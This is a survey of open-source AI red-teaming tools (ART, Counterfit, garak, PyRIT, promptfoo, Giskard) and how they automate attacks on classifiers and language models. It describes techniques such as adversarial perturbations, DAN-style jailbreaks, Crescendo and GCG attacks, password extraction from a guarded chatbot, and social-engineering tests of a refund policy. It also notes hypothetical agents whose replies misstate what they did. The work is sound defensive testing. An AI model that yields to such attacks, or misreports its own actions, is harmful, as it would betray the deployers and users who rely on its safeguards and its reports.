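# Open-source software tools for AI red teaming: PyRIT, garak, Counterfit, promptfoo, ART and Giskard

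## What red-teaming tools automate, and the first ones: ART and Counterfit

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on its owner's behalf to learn how it fails. The practice comes from computer security. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe security red teaming as an independent team exploiting a system by any means possible, which helps the owner judge how likely an attack is. Red teams for generative models, which write text or make images, look for more than break-ins. Microsoft (2024) says its own red team also looks for unfair and inaccurate output.

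Much of this work is repetitive. A tester tries hundreds of variants of one kind of attack, reads each reply and records what worked, and a program can do most of that faster. Six open-source programs that do this are IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Microsoft's Counterfit and PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, promptfoo (which OpenAI bought in 2026) and Giskard. ART and Counterfit are the oldest, and they mostly attack models that sort inputs into classes. The other four mainly test language models and the applications built on them.

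### The shared design

The programs have the same four parts, though they use different names for them. A connection links the program to the target, the model or application under attack, which may be a file on the tester's disk or a web service. A source of attacks supplies the inputs. An evaluator checks whether each attack succeeded (garak calls this a detector, PyRIT a scorer and promptfoo a grader). A record stores the inputs, replies and verdicts for later review.

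Attacks on language models can be static or adaptive. A static attack uses a prompt from a fixed collection. This suits comparisons, because two versions of a model can face exactly the same test. In an adaptive attack, a second model writes each prompt based on the target's earlier replies and tries a new approach after a refusal. Microsoft draws a related distinction between single messages, which take less computing time, and whole conversations, which are closer to how a real adversary behaves.

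Evaluators can similarly be rule-based or model-based. A rule-based evaluator applies a fixed test, such as whether a classifier's label changed or whether a reply contains a certain string. A model-based evaluator passes the reply to another model, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model with written instructions. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but a string match misses the same content when it is worded differently. A model can recognize the meaning despite different wording, but it also makes mistakes.

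The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that the evaluator labels successful ÷ all attempts

The success rate depends on whether the denominator is attempts or prompts. If a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each, and 20 of the prompts succeed once each, the rate is 2% of the 1,000 attempts but 20% of the prompts. This gap is common with generative models because the same input can produce a different output each time.

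### Adversarial examples

ART and Counterfit grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies three features by the weights (1, −2, 1) and adds the results, assigning class A if the total is above zero and class B if it is below. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.2, which is class A. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, lowering the first and third and raising the second. The new input (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) scores 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.0 = −0.2, which is class B.

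The score fell by 0.4, which is the step of 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes (1 + 2 + 1). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why this effect grows with the number of input features. If an input has n features and the average weight has size m, a step of ε on each feature shifts the score by ε·m·n. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight size of 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel moves the score by 10. Random noise of the same strength moves it far less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

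A neural network has no single list of weights whose signs an attacker could copy. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient of the training error instead:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. For each feature, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that increases the error, and one backward pass through the network computes all the signs. The resulting change only approximates the most harmful one for a neural network, but it is exact for a linear classifier trained by logistic regression, where no other change within the same limit per feature increases the error more.

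Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, using an ε of 0.25. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The researchers then trained a larger version of the network on both clean and adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training, and the error rate on such attacks fell to 17.9%.

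They also took the method's success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation has held up less well than the method, which testing tools can use whether or not the explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

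### What ART automates

CleverHans, an earlier library of such attacks, already offered the fast gradient sign method as a ready-made function (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). IBM's original paper on ART, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), emphasizes a common interface. The user wraps a model from any supported machine-learning library in an ART classifier object, and every attack then works on that object through the same "generate" command. Developers therefore write each attack only once, and testers can run a dozen attacks on a model with small changes to the code.

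The paper lists 17 evasion attacks, which alter the input of a finished model. Several build on the fast gradient sign method. One variant raises ε in small steps until the class changes. On the three-feature classifier above, it would stop just past 0.05. Projected gradient descent takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original input. The Carlini and Wagner attack is designed to find the least visible change that still works. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty, which drops to zero only once the attacker's chosen class scores higher than every other class by a set margin. A binary search then finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

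All of these need the model's gradients, which requires full access to its internals. Researchers call this white-box access. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send inputs and read the model's answers. The attacker can still attack a substitute model and hope that the adversarial examples also work on the target, as they often do between image classifiers, or estimate the gradient from many queries. ART supports black-box attacks on any model that a Python function can call, including one behind a company's web service, but these attacks take a great many requests.

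IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page names three more threats besides evasion:

- Poisoning manipulates the training data in order to control the model, for instance by planting a backdoor that a chosen pattern in the input later sets off.
- Extraction steals a model by querying it until the attacker can build a copy.
- Inference attacks the privacy of the training data. A membership inference attack, for example, tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in it.

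The version 1.0.0 paper does not include extraction and inference attacks. Developers added them later and kept working on them for years. Version 1.17.0 added black-box membership inference that does not need the true labels, according to Safety CLI's *adversarial robustness toolbox* changelog.

ART also contains defences, so it can be used to test protections as well as attack models. The project page of the Linux Foundation, whose AI arm took ART over from IBM in July 2020, listed 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. Some defences clean up the input before it reaches the model, for instance by JPEG compression. Others adjust the outputs, retrain the model on adversarial examples, convert it into a hardened version or flag suspicious inputs while it runs. To detect poisoning, ART groups the training samples by the activity they cause in the neural network, and manipulated samples tend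 to form their own cluster. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* reports good results for this method on known backdoor attacks, but those results don't show how well it works on new ones.

ART's latest release, 1.20.1, is dated 7 July 2025. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page, the previous version added support for recent versions of the object detector YOLO and dropped two old machine-learning libraries. Observers disagree about the project's health. In May 2026 Beam, a service that rates software projects, classified ART as "dying" and dated the last change to its code to 13 November 2025. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* dashboard lists it as "active", with responsive maintainers, but also gives a median response time of 30 days and counts only three active maintainers. The project is probably best described as slow. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*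 entry describes a flaw in how ART loads model files, which lets a maliciously prepared file run code on the tester's machine. ART has had no release since the flaw received its number. Anyone who uses ART on models from untrusted sources should do so on an isolated computer.

### Counterfit

ART assumes a user who writes Python and knows machine learning. Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and found that most security staff did not have this background. The introduction to the resulting paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues states that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, a figure Microsoft repeated when it launched Counterfit. The paper's findings section gives 22 out of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, but both figures are just under nine in ten. The sample had no startups, included many security-sensitive organisations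 and came mostly from the United States and Europe, so it is a poor basis for claims about industry as a whole. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the attack that existing libraries handled best.

Microsoft released Counterfit on 3 May 2021, as Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) reported. Microsoft had started with scripts for attacking individual models and combined them into one command-line program. Counterfit has few attacks of its own and is a layer over existing libraries, at first ART and TextAttack (a library of attacks on text classifiers). Its commands resemble those of Metasploit, a program that penetration testers already knew. It also logs each attack and lets a team repeat the same scan after every fix.

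Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* records a complete session. The tester wanted Husky AI, a model that decides whether a picture shows a husky, to classify a photograph of a plush rabbit as one. The tester first typed "new", and Counterfit created template files for a target. The tester then added two short functions to these files, one to load the model and its sample pictures and one to return the model's scores for a picture. The command "interact huskyai" selected the target, and in a trial prediction the model scored the rabbit 0.02 for "husky" and 0.98 for "not husky".

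The tester then loaded ART's collection of attacks with "load art" and chose a black-box method from it with "use hop_skip_jump". HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, while keeping it on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. The tester could review the settings, such as the limit of 50 iterations, before typing "run". Counterfit saved the pictures from before and after the attack in a results folder. The altered rabbit was quick to make but heavily distorted, and the tester suggested trying other settings. Software can easily check whether the label changed, but the tester has to decide whether a person would still call the picture a rabbit and whether anyone could profit from the mistake.

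Microsoft released a new version of Counterfit later in 2021. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), it added white-box attacks, extraction, inference and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour. It also used a library called AugLy to add everyday corruptions such as blur and cropping. It did not add poisoning attacks, which were the interviewees' main worry.

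In March 2023, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, announced Arsenal, a plug-in it had built with Microsoft (MITRE, 2023). Arsenal lets CALDERA, MITRE's platform for imitating an attacker inside a company network, launch Counterfit's attacks. The attacks follow the categories of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of known methods against machine-learning systems. A security team could use the plug-in to rehearse an attack on a model as one stage of a larger intrusion. MITRE acknowledged that the plug-in began with a limited number of attacker profiles.

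Development stopped soon afterwards. The last change to Counterfit's repository was on 4 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. Microsoft had not archived the repository as of March 2025, so it carried no formal notice that work had ended. Microsoft's *Counterfit* page still lists version 1.1.0 and includes instructions to set up Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024.

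By then Microsoft had turned its attention to generative models, and it wrote in 2024 that Counterfit "did not meet our needs" for them, although the tool remained useful for traditional systems. A Counterfit target has a fixed list of possible answers, "husky" and "not husky" in the session above, and an attack succeeds when the answer changes. But a chatbot can word a harmful reply in countless ways, and it may refuse a prompt once and answer it in full the next time. The useful attacks on chatbots are also persuasive sentences, which small changes to pixels or words do not produce. Microsoft built a separate tool, PyRIT, for generative models.

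### How to read the adoption figures

People who compare these tools often cite their popularity, but the usual measures show different things. A star on the code-hosting site GitHub is a bookmark that takes one click, and the person who adds it may never install the program. The Linux Foundation warns on its dashboards that star counts can be artificially inflated. Downloads are closer to a measure of use, but they count installations rather than people, so a company whose automated tests reinstall a package after every code change can add hundreds a week. Vendors that publish user numbers decide who counts as a user, and outsiders can rarely check. Inclusion in another product is harder to fake, since engineers had to trust the tool enough to build on it. For example, Counterfit uses ART, and Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced that PyRIT was now part of the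 company's Azure AI Foundry platform. However, inclusion doesn't show how many customers ever turn the feature on.

ART had 6,028 stars in June 2026, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page. That month, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 1,904,906 total downloads and 27,716 in the preceding 30 days, including automated traffic. About a year earlier, ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed about 33,000 a month. The two services may count slightly differently, so the drop is weak evidence of decline, but there is no sign of growth. The Linux Foundation counts contributors from 126 organisations, which suggests that ART has gained a real following among researchers and companies over the years.

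There is less evidence of Counterfit's use. OECD's *Counterfit* entry, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, shows 942 stars, 161 copies made by other developers ("forks") and no use cases. The project had 842 stars in March 2025, so it seems to have gained a hundred while nobody was developing it. Microsoft called the tool "heavily downloaded" in 2021 without giving a number. Users install it from its repository. The package named "counterfit" in Python's public index is unrelated, and Ecosyste.ms' *counterfit* page describes it as a simulator for internet-connected hardware with about a thousand downloads a month.

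## garak and PyRIT: fixed prompts and adaptive conversations

garak and PyRIT both attack language models, but they divide the work differently between program and user. garak is a scanner: the user names a target, and garak runs a ready-made set of attacks on it and prints the results. PyRIT is a toolkit from which a red team builds its own attacks. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare their program to Nmap, a scanner that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses. garak does the same with prompts and replies. When Microsoft launched PyRIT on 22 February 2024, as the tool for generative models that Counterfit could not be, it credited garak as existing work in the field. The two have since grown more alike. garak now has attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and PyRIT has a scanner.

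### One garak probe from prompt to report

garak is made up of plug-ins. A generator connects it to the target, which can be a model on the user's computer, a commercial web service or any Python function that returns text. A probe contains the attacks on one particular weakness, and a detector checks the replies for that weakness. A buff changes the prompts before garak sends them, for instance by paraphrasing them or encoding them in Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. A harness runs the probes and detectors in order.

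The "DAN" probes are a simple example. The letters stand for "do anything now", and prompts of this type ask the model to play a character without rules, whose replies carry a tag. To try one on GPT-2, an old and small language model, the user types one command that names the model and the probe. garak then works through these steps:

1. The harness loads the probe and reads in its code which detectors to use.
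2. The generator sends the prompt five times, the default that NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives.
3. garak saves the prompt and the replies in its report file with status 1, which means that no detector has checked them yet.
4. The detector searches each reply for the tag "[DAN]". A reply that contains it is a hit, and any other reply is a pass. garak saves the entry again, now with status 2.
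5. garak adds up the results and prints a line on the screen. If one reply of the five had the tag, the line shows FAIL, 4 passes out of 5 and an attack success rate of 20%. The hit also goes into a separate log.

The tag is easy to find, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model dropped its rules. garak counts a reply as a hit if it shows the tag and then declines the request, and as a pass if it complies without the tag. The developers acknowledge the
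second problem in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. Some other detectors are more reliable. One checks a public index to see whether the software packages that a model recommends exist, since attackers can register an invented name and put malicious code behind it. For toxicity and misleading claims, garak uses trained classifiers. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that garak's reported success rates depend on the evaluator.

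### The collection and the attack generator

By December 2026 NVIDIA counted more than 190 probes in garak, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked data, invented facts and much else. The probes include fewer distinct attacks than that, because variants of one attack often count as separate probes. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference*, which lists garak's probes for the company's NeMo audit service, includes three just for ANSI codes, the control characters that can change what a terminal window displays.

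A low success rate also doesn't always mean that a model is safe. In an NVIDIA example, instructions hidden in various encodings worked much better on ChatGPT than on an older GPT-3 model. The attacks probably failed more often on the older model because it could not decode most of the instructions.

Many of the probes send fixed prompts. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a known set of prompts becomes less useful as developers fix the problems it reveals. They therefore built an attack-generation module, "atkgen", in which a second model converses with the target. They took published conversations in which people had tried to provoke a language model and used a detector to select those where the model became toxic. They then trained GPT-2 on pairs consisting of a model's reply and the person's next message, so that it learned to write the attacker's side. During a scan, garak gives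 GPT-2 the target's latest reply and sends the target whatever GPT-2 writes next. According to garak's user guide, the exchange continues for a fixed number of turns or until the target repeats itself.

The module drew toxic replies from all seven models in the paper's results, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The rate for GPT-4 was 2.9%. The samples were small. The paper reports ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, with five replies per conversation, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only one or two replies. The attacker had also been trained on public data that many developers use to make their models safer, so the targets may have been trained on similar attacks. garak can log its own successful attacks as new training data, but in December 2024 NVIDIA still described the module as a prototype.

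Later versions have more capable adaptive attacks. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security programs, version 0.15.0 added a multi-turn attack called GOAT and a probe aimed at the tools of AI agents (models that can act through other software).

### How garak reports uncertainty

Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and a failure that matters in one application may be harmless in another. But the developers have added several features that make the results easier to compare.

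Since version 0.14.1, garak has reported confidence intervals for attack success rates. It draws random samples from its existing results, calculates each sample's success rate, and gives the range containing the middle 95% of those rates. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of a 45.23% success rate with an interval from 40.50% to 50.30%. The calculation requires at least 30 results, so the five replies in the DAN example would get no interval. It accounts for the detector's errors if the developers have measured them. Otherwise, it assumes the detector is perfect, so the success rate can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

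A second measure, hit@k, estimates how often at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. If c of a prompt's n replies were hits, the estimate is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages these values over all prompts. The developers' reason for adding the measure is that an attacker can keep trying and only needs one success, so a 20% success rate makes a working jailbreak look milder than it is.

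garak also compares the target with a group of recent models of different sizes, with no more than two from any provider. garak's *Calibration* explains the resulting Z-score, which is the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the group passes 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A target that passes 75% of the time then scores +1.5, which garak's scale describes as much better than average, even though one attack in four still works. The HTML report turns both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5. When it combines several grades, it keeps the lowest, so that a good result cannot hide a bad one.

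These scores do not determine whether a behaviour is a failure. Derczynski and colleagues argue that this depends on the deployer's policy, and that without a policy there is no failure. garak has since moved in that direction with *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which organises a scan by the behaviours the tester wants to provoke. The tester still has to decide which behaviours matter for the application.

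### PyRIT's parts

PyRIT expects the tester to design more of the attack. Lopez Munoz and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe a set of parts that a team can replace one by one:

- A target receives the prompts. It can be a model's web service or a complete application, which PyRIT can also operate through a web browser.
- A dataset supplies the prompts, or templates for them.
- A converter changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it, much like a buff in garak. Testers can chain several, for instance to translate a prompt and then encode it.
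- A scorer judges the reply, either with a yes or no or on a scale.
- Memory is a database of all messages and scores, which lets the team search old results or repeat a conversation.

The attack logic, which Microsoft first called an orchestrator, joins these parts. The simplest kind of attack is static, sending each prompt in a dataset once and scoring the replies. In an adaptive attack, the tester writes a goal, and an attacker model writes the first message. PyRIT passes the message through any converters to the target, stores the reply and has the scorer check it. If the goal isn't met, the attacker model writes another message based on the reply, up to a set number of turns.

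PyRIT also includes published attacks with more elaborate logic. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Outside contributors added that method and GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.

Microsoft rewrote much of this structure in version 0.10.0. According to its *Releases* notes, older versions used one type of object for both prompts and prompt templates, and blurred the line between a prompt and an objective. An objective might be to get an offensive joke, while the prompt wraps the request in a story about a late grandmother. The distinction matters for scoring, because a reply that plays along with the story but contains no such joke has not met the objective.

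### Gandalf and Phi-3

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrate the adaptive loop on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password and has stronger defences at each level. They gave an attacker model the goal of obtaining the password, and the model wrote its own messages to the chatbot. They report that it succeeded on levels 1 to 4.

The printed transcripts also show scorer errors. In the appendix's level 1 conversation, the chatbot gives the password as COLOLOCO instead of COCOLOCO, but the scorer returns True. It also returns True in two other transcripts, one where the chatbot gives only letters and one where its answer lacks an E. An exchange in the main text does contain the right level 1 password, so these errors don't mean the attack fails on that level. A person could probably guess the password from such a near miss, but an automated loop would stop when the scorer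 returned True and record a password that doesn't work. The game accepts or rejects each guess, so entering the word there would have exposed the error.

In the paper's other case, a real project, Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to test Phi-3, a family of small language models, before their release. Over six weeks, the team tested 15 categories of harm with more than a thousand prompts. In repeated rounds, the red team reported failures, the developers retrained the models, and the red team tested them again. A thousand prompts is about 67 per category, and fewer in total than a single large garak scan can send. PyRIT was useful here mainly because it let the team repeat the tests on every new version.

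Microsoft wrote this account of its own tool. The figures measure how much testing the team did, but they give little indication of how much time PyRIT saved or how many problems remained. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, also at Microsoft, report that PyRIT let the red team move from entirely manual probing to work supported by automation.

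### The 1.x releases

Microsoft released PyRIT 1.0.0 on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to the consultancy Rubinlake's page *PyRIT Assess*. By December the current version was 1.2.1, which Microsoft's *PyRIT* page presents as three tools in one package. A command-line scanner runs repeatable tests. CoPyRIT, a graphical interface, lets testers explore a system and review results in a web browser. The Python framework is for teams that want to build their own attacks. Microsoft refers readers to a newer paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, for the toolkit's design principles.

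The scanner is the part of PyRIT most similar to garak. The user picks a scenario, which combines attacks, prompts and scorers, and runs it against a target. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* documentation lists scenarios for jailbreaks, leaked data, scams and cyberattacks, among others. One family of scenarios is named after garak and tests targets with encoded prompts. Version 1.0.0 added more techniques from garak, including web injection, where a model's output carries an attack into a web page. A team can run a scenario automatically after each change to its application and use the framework for problems that need a custom attack.

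People can still intervene in an automated conversation. In Talk Python's interview *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, members of Microsoft's PyRIT team explain that a tester can edit a prompt before it is sent or decide the score in place of a model. This helps when a scorer is unreliable, but it takes up the time that automation was meant to save.

### Adoption

garak had about twice as many GitHub stars as PyRIT in early 2026. In February, AppSec Santa listed 6,938 for garak, while Cankurt, in *PyRIT*, gave 3,400 for Microsoft's tool. PyRIT had grown from 1,500 in July 2024 and reached about 4,500 by autumn 2026. Rubinlake also reports about 80,000 downloads of PyRIT in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. That is nearly three times ART's monthly figure from June, although the two numbers come from different counting services.

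The products and projects that rely on each tool are better evidence of use. Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. The AI Red Teaming Agent in Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry) applies PyRIT's attacks to a customer's system and reports the attack success rate. The open-source scanner contains a matching scenario, so a team can run this type of test without the cloud service. Outside Microsoft, Databricks included PyRIT in BlackIce, a package of 14 security tools that it announced in January 2026.

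NVIDIA backs garak's development and uses it with its own products. garak can attack applications protected by NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, an investor research piece, notes that the NeMo Guardrails documentation also uses garak for vulnerability scans. NVIDIA claims on its *garak* website that many companies have built successful products on the scanner, but names none of them there. Microsoft copied garak's techniques into PyRIT, which is stronger evidence because Microsoft has a competing tool.

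*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) likewise places both among the most widely adopted frameworks. It presents a rival tool from the company Dreadnode, in which the tester describes a goal in ordinary language and an agent assembles the attack. The paper criticizes garak and PyRIT for requiring operators to configure the tests themselves.

### PyRIT against agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, examined whether PyRIT can test AI agents. Its staff and volunteers worked with the OWASP AI Exchange, a project on AI security, and connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and to models on Microsoft's cloud. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), published on 15 June, they reached these verdicts:

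| What the tester wants to check | PyRIT's support |
|---|---|
| Attacks over several turns | Full |
| Convincing an agent that it has a higher role | Supported with custom prompts and scorers |
| Planting false memories | Supported, but judged only from replies |
| Misuse of tools | Partial: PyRIT sees the reply, not the tool call |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial: no built-in detection of gradual change |
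| An agent's internal state | None |
| Several agents working together | None |

The limits all arise because PyRIT reads text. If a tester asks an agent to make an unauthorised payment and the agent replies that it has sent the money, PyRIT can score the reply as a success even if the agent never contacted the payment system. An agent could also refuse in its reply after making the payment. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to connect PyRIT to the agent's own records or run the agent in a simulated environment.

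The Cloud Security Alliance also found that PyRIT still depends heavily on experts. Many commercial models refuse to write attack prompts, so a tester may have to try several before finding a suitable attacker. Scoring quality also varies with the model. Beginners may find the number of options daunting.

These observations are more useful than the evaluation's numbers. The evaluation puts PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red teaming, 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for checking what an agent actually does, but shows no calculation for these figures. A test plan in the appendix gives 18 refusals out of 20 prompts for false memories and 19 out of 20 for tool misuse, but then lists running the tests as a next step, so these results are probably sample output.

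The evaluation also predates version 1.0.0 and uses the old orchestrator names. Its criticism that PyRIT has few ready-made tests was already partly out of date by May 2026, when Microsoft's documentation listed the scanner's scenarios.

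## promptfoo and Giskard: tests written for one application

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can issue refunds. The shop takes returns for 30 days, and refunds after that need a manager's code. On day 45 a customer writes that a manager has already agreed by phone, and the assistant pays without asking for the code. A general set of prompts will probably miss this failure, because their author didn't know the shop's rule. An evaluator that looks for harmful content would miss it too, because "Your refund is on its way" contains nothing harmful and would have been a correct reply on day 10.

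Ian Webster, who started promptfoo as a side project while working at the chat company Discord, calls such failures "application-level". Other examples in The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool* (2026) are a support bot that reveals the contents of a database and a homework tutor that strays into politics.

promptfoo and Giskard look for these failures by having a language model write the tests. The model receives a description of the application and a type of failure, and it writes messages that a user of that application might send to cause the failure. The evaluator also works from the description. PyRIT's attacker models can adapt to an application as well, but there the tester writes each goal.

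### A promptfoo run

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by a security firm, describes promptfoo as a combination of three models: the target, an attacker and a grader. A configuration file tells promptfoo how to use them. The user can write the file by hand or fill in a web form, which opens with the command "promptfoo redteam setup". For the shop assistant, the main settings could look like this:

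| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions and issues refunds. Customers may see only their own orders. |
| Target | The web service behind the shop's chat window |
| Plugins | 20 plugins, including a custom policy: no refund after 30 days without a manager's code |
| Strategies | Basic, Base64, Crescendo |

The **purpose** is the description promptfoo uses to write and grade the tests. Promptfoo's *Getting started* advises users to state who uses the system and what information and actions those people should have access to. A sample description of a healthcare assistant includes the format of patient numbers, which helps the attacker model write believable requests.

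Each promptfoo plugin generates test cases, five by default, for one kind of failure. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 plugins in June 2026. One covers order fraud and abuse of refund policies, and another checks whether the assistant makes legal commitments without supervision. Eleven plugins take their prompts from published research collections, so promptfoo also has general tests.

A team uses the custom policy plugin to test a rule of its own. For the shop, the plugin might generate one message from a customer who claims to have a manager's approval and another from a customer who blames the courier for the delay. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* recommends writing one rule per policy and including any exceptions and likely pressure tactics.

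**Strategies.** A strategy turns the test cases into attacks. "Basic" sends them as written, while others apply methods also used in garak and PyRIT, such as Base64 encoding and Crescendo conversations. The Hydra strategy stores information from earlier conversations in a scan and uses it in later ones. Testers can apply several strategies in a row. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, an adaptive attack ends when the evaluation finds a vulnerability or the attempts run out.

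Twenty plugins with five tests each produce 100 test cases, and Base64 and Crescendo each add another 100. If every Crescendo conversation takes ten messages, a run sends the target 1,200 requests.

The command `promptfoo redteam run` saves the test cases in a file and sends the attacks to the target. The target can be a bare model, a web service, a page that promptfoo operates through a browser, or anything a script can reach.

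The grader checks each reply against the application's purpose and the plugin's criteria. A team can add sample replies marked as passes or failures, or instructions that override the standard criteria. For example, a bank could tell the grader to allow replies that name investment funds and fail only those that specifically advise buying one.

A grader that receives only the reply cannot check whether the assistant issued the refund, a weakness it shares with PyRIT's scorers. The team can reduce this problem by writing its own custom script that returns the payment record with the reply.

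promptfoo's report groups failures by type and severity, and lists the messages behind each one along with suggested fixes. Each plugin has a preset severity. promptfoo doesn't calculate what a failure would cost the shop, so the shop itself would have to mark its refund rule as critical.

### Rerunning the tests after every change

A new model or a reworded instruction can bring back a failure the team has already fixed. Software teams catch these failures through continuous integration, in which a server automatically tests each proposed change. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives examples that run quality tests whenever someone edits a prompt, and a red-team scan every night. Promptfoo's GitHub add-on can post the quality test results next to the proposed change for reviewers to see, a step Promptfoo describes as automatic.

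The team decides which results should block a release. One of the sample scripts blocks it when fewer than 95% of tests pass. With the shop's 300 attacks, that threshold would allow a release even if 15 succeeded, so a team that cares about a particular rule should probably require every test of that rule to pass.

It also matters whether the tests stay the same between runs. "redteam run" writes tests and runs them, while "redteam eval" runs a saved set. If the attacker model has written new tests since the last run, a better score may only mean that the new tests were easier. A saved set avoids this problem but becomes outdated, like any static collection. The "retry" strategy is a compromise that combines new tests with ones the target failed earlier.

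### What leaves the user's machine, and what costs money

promptfoo always contacts the target from the user's own machine. Writing and grading the tests can happen elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that, without an OpenAI key or a ChatGPT login, the company's servers do both. They then receive the application's description, the prompts, the target's replies and the user's email address. With an OpenAI key, the work goes through the user's OpenAI account, and Promptfoo's servers usually get only usage statistics, which the user can switch off.

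Some features work only through Promptfoo's servers, including the plugins for harmful content, bias and medical errors, and two of the three default strategies. Users who turn off remote generation lose these features. The shop could still test its refund rule, because the custom policy plugin works with the team's own model. Turning off remote generation does not guarantee that promptfoo stays offline. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* tells users who need a strictly offline system to either block network access as well or buy the on-premise version.

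The free version allows 10,000 "probes" a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A probe here is a single request to the target, not a whole set of attacks as in garak. At 1,200 requests a run, the shop's nightly scan would hit the limit on the ninth day. Promptfoo says the limit applies even to users who run the attacker model on their own hardware. Paying customers get higher limits, shared dashboards, continuous monitoring and support, at individually negotiated prices.

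### Giskard's two models

promptfoo's plugins come with a type of failure already defined. Giskard, from a French company of the same name, added a step in which a model first works out what the application should do. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined version 2.14.4 at Fujitsu's research arm. Its tailored tests worked as follows:

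1. The user describes the application.
2. A requirements model turns the description into rules that the replies must satisfy. For some attacks, Giskard uses a ready-made list instead.
3. An attacker model writes prompts intended to make the application break those rules.
4. An evaluator model checks the replies against the same rules and explains its verdict.

Brokman and colleagues illustrate the process with a "Workshop Organizer AI". For such an assistant, the requirements model might generate a rule against revealing participants' contact details. The attacker model could then generate a message from a supposed speaker who urgently needs the list of participants. A general set of prompts would probably not include that request, and the evaluator could judge the reply against the written rule. However, an unsuitable rule spoils both the attack and the verdict, as happened in one of the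 paper's examples.

The comparison covered four scanners but not promptfoo. Of the four, only Giskard automatically tailored its attacks to a user's description. Its test suite had 190 prompts, far fewer than garak's 3,947.

### Giskard version 3

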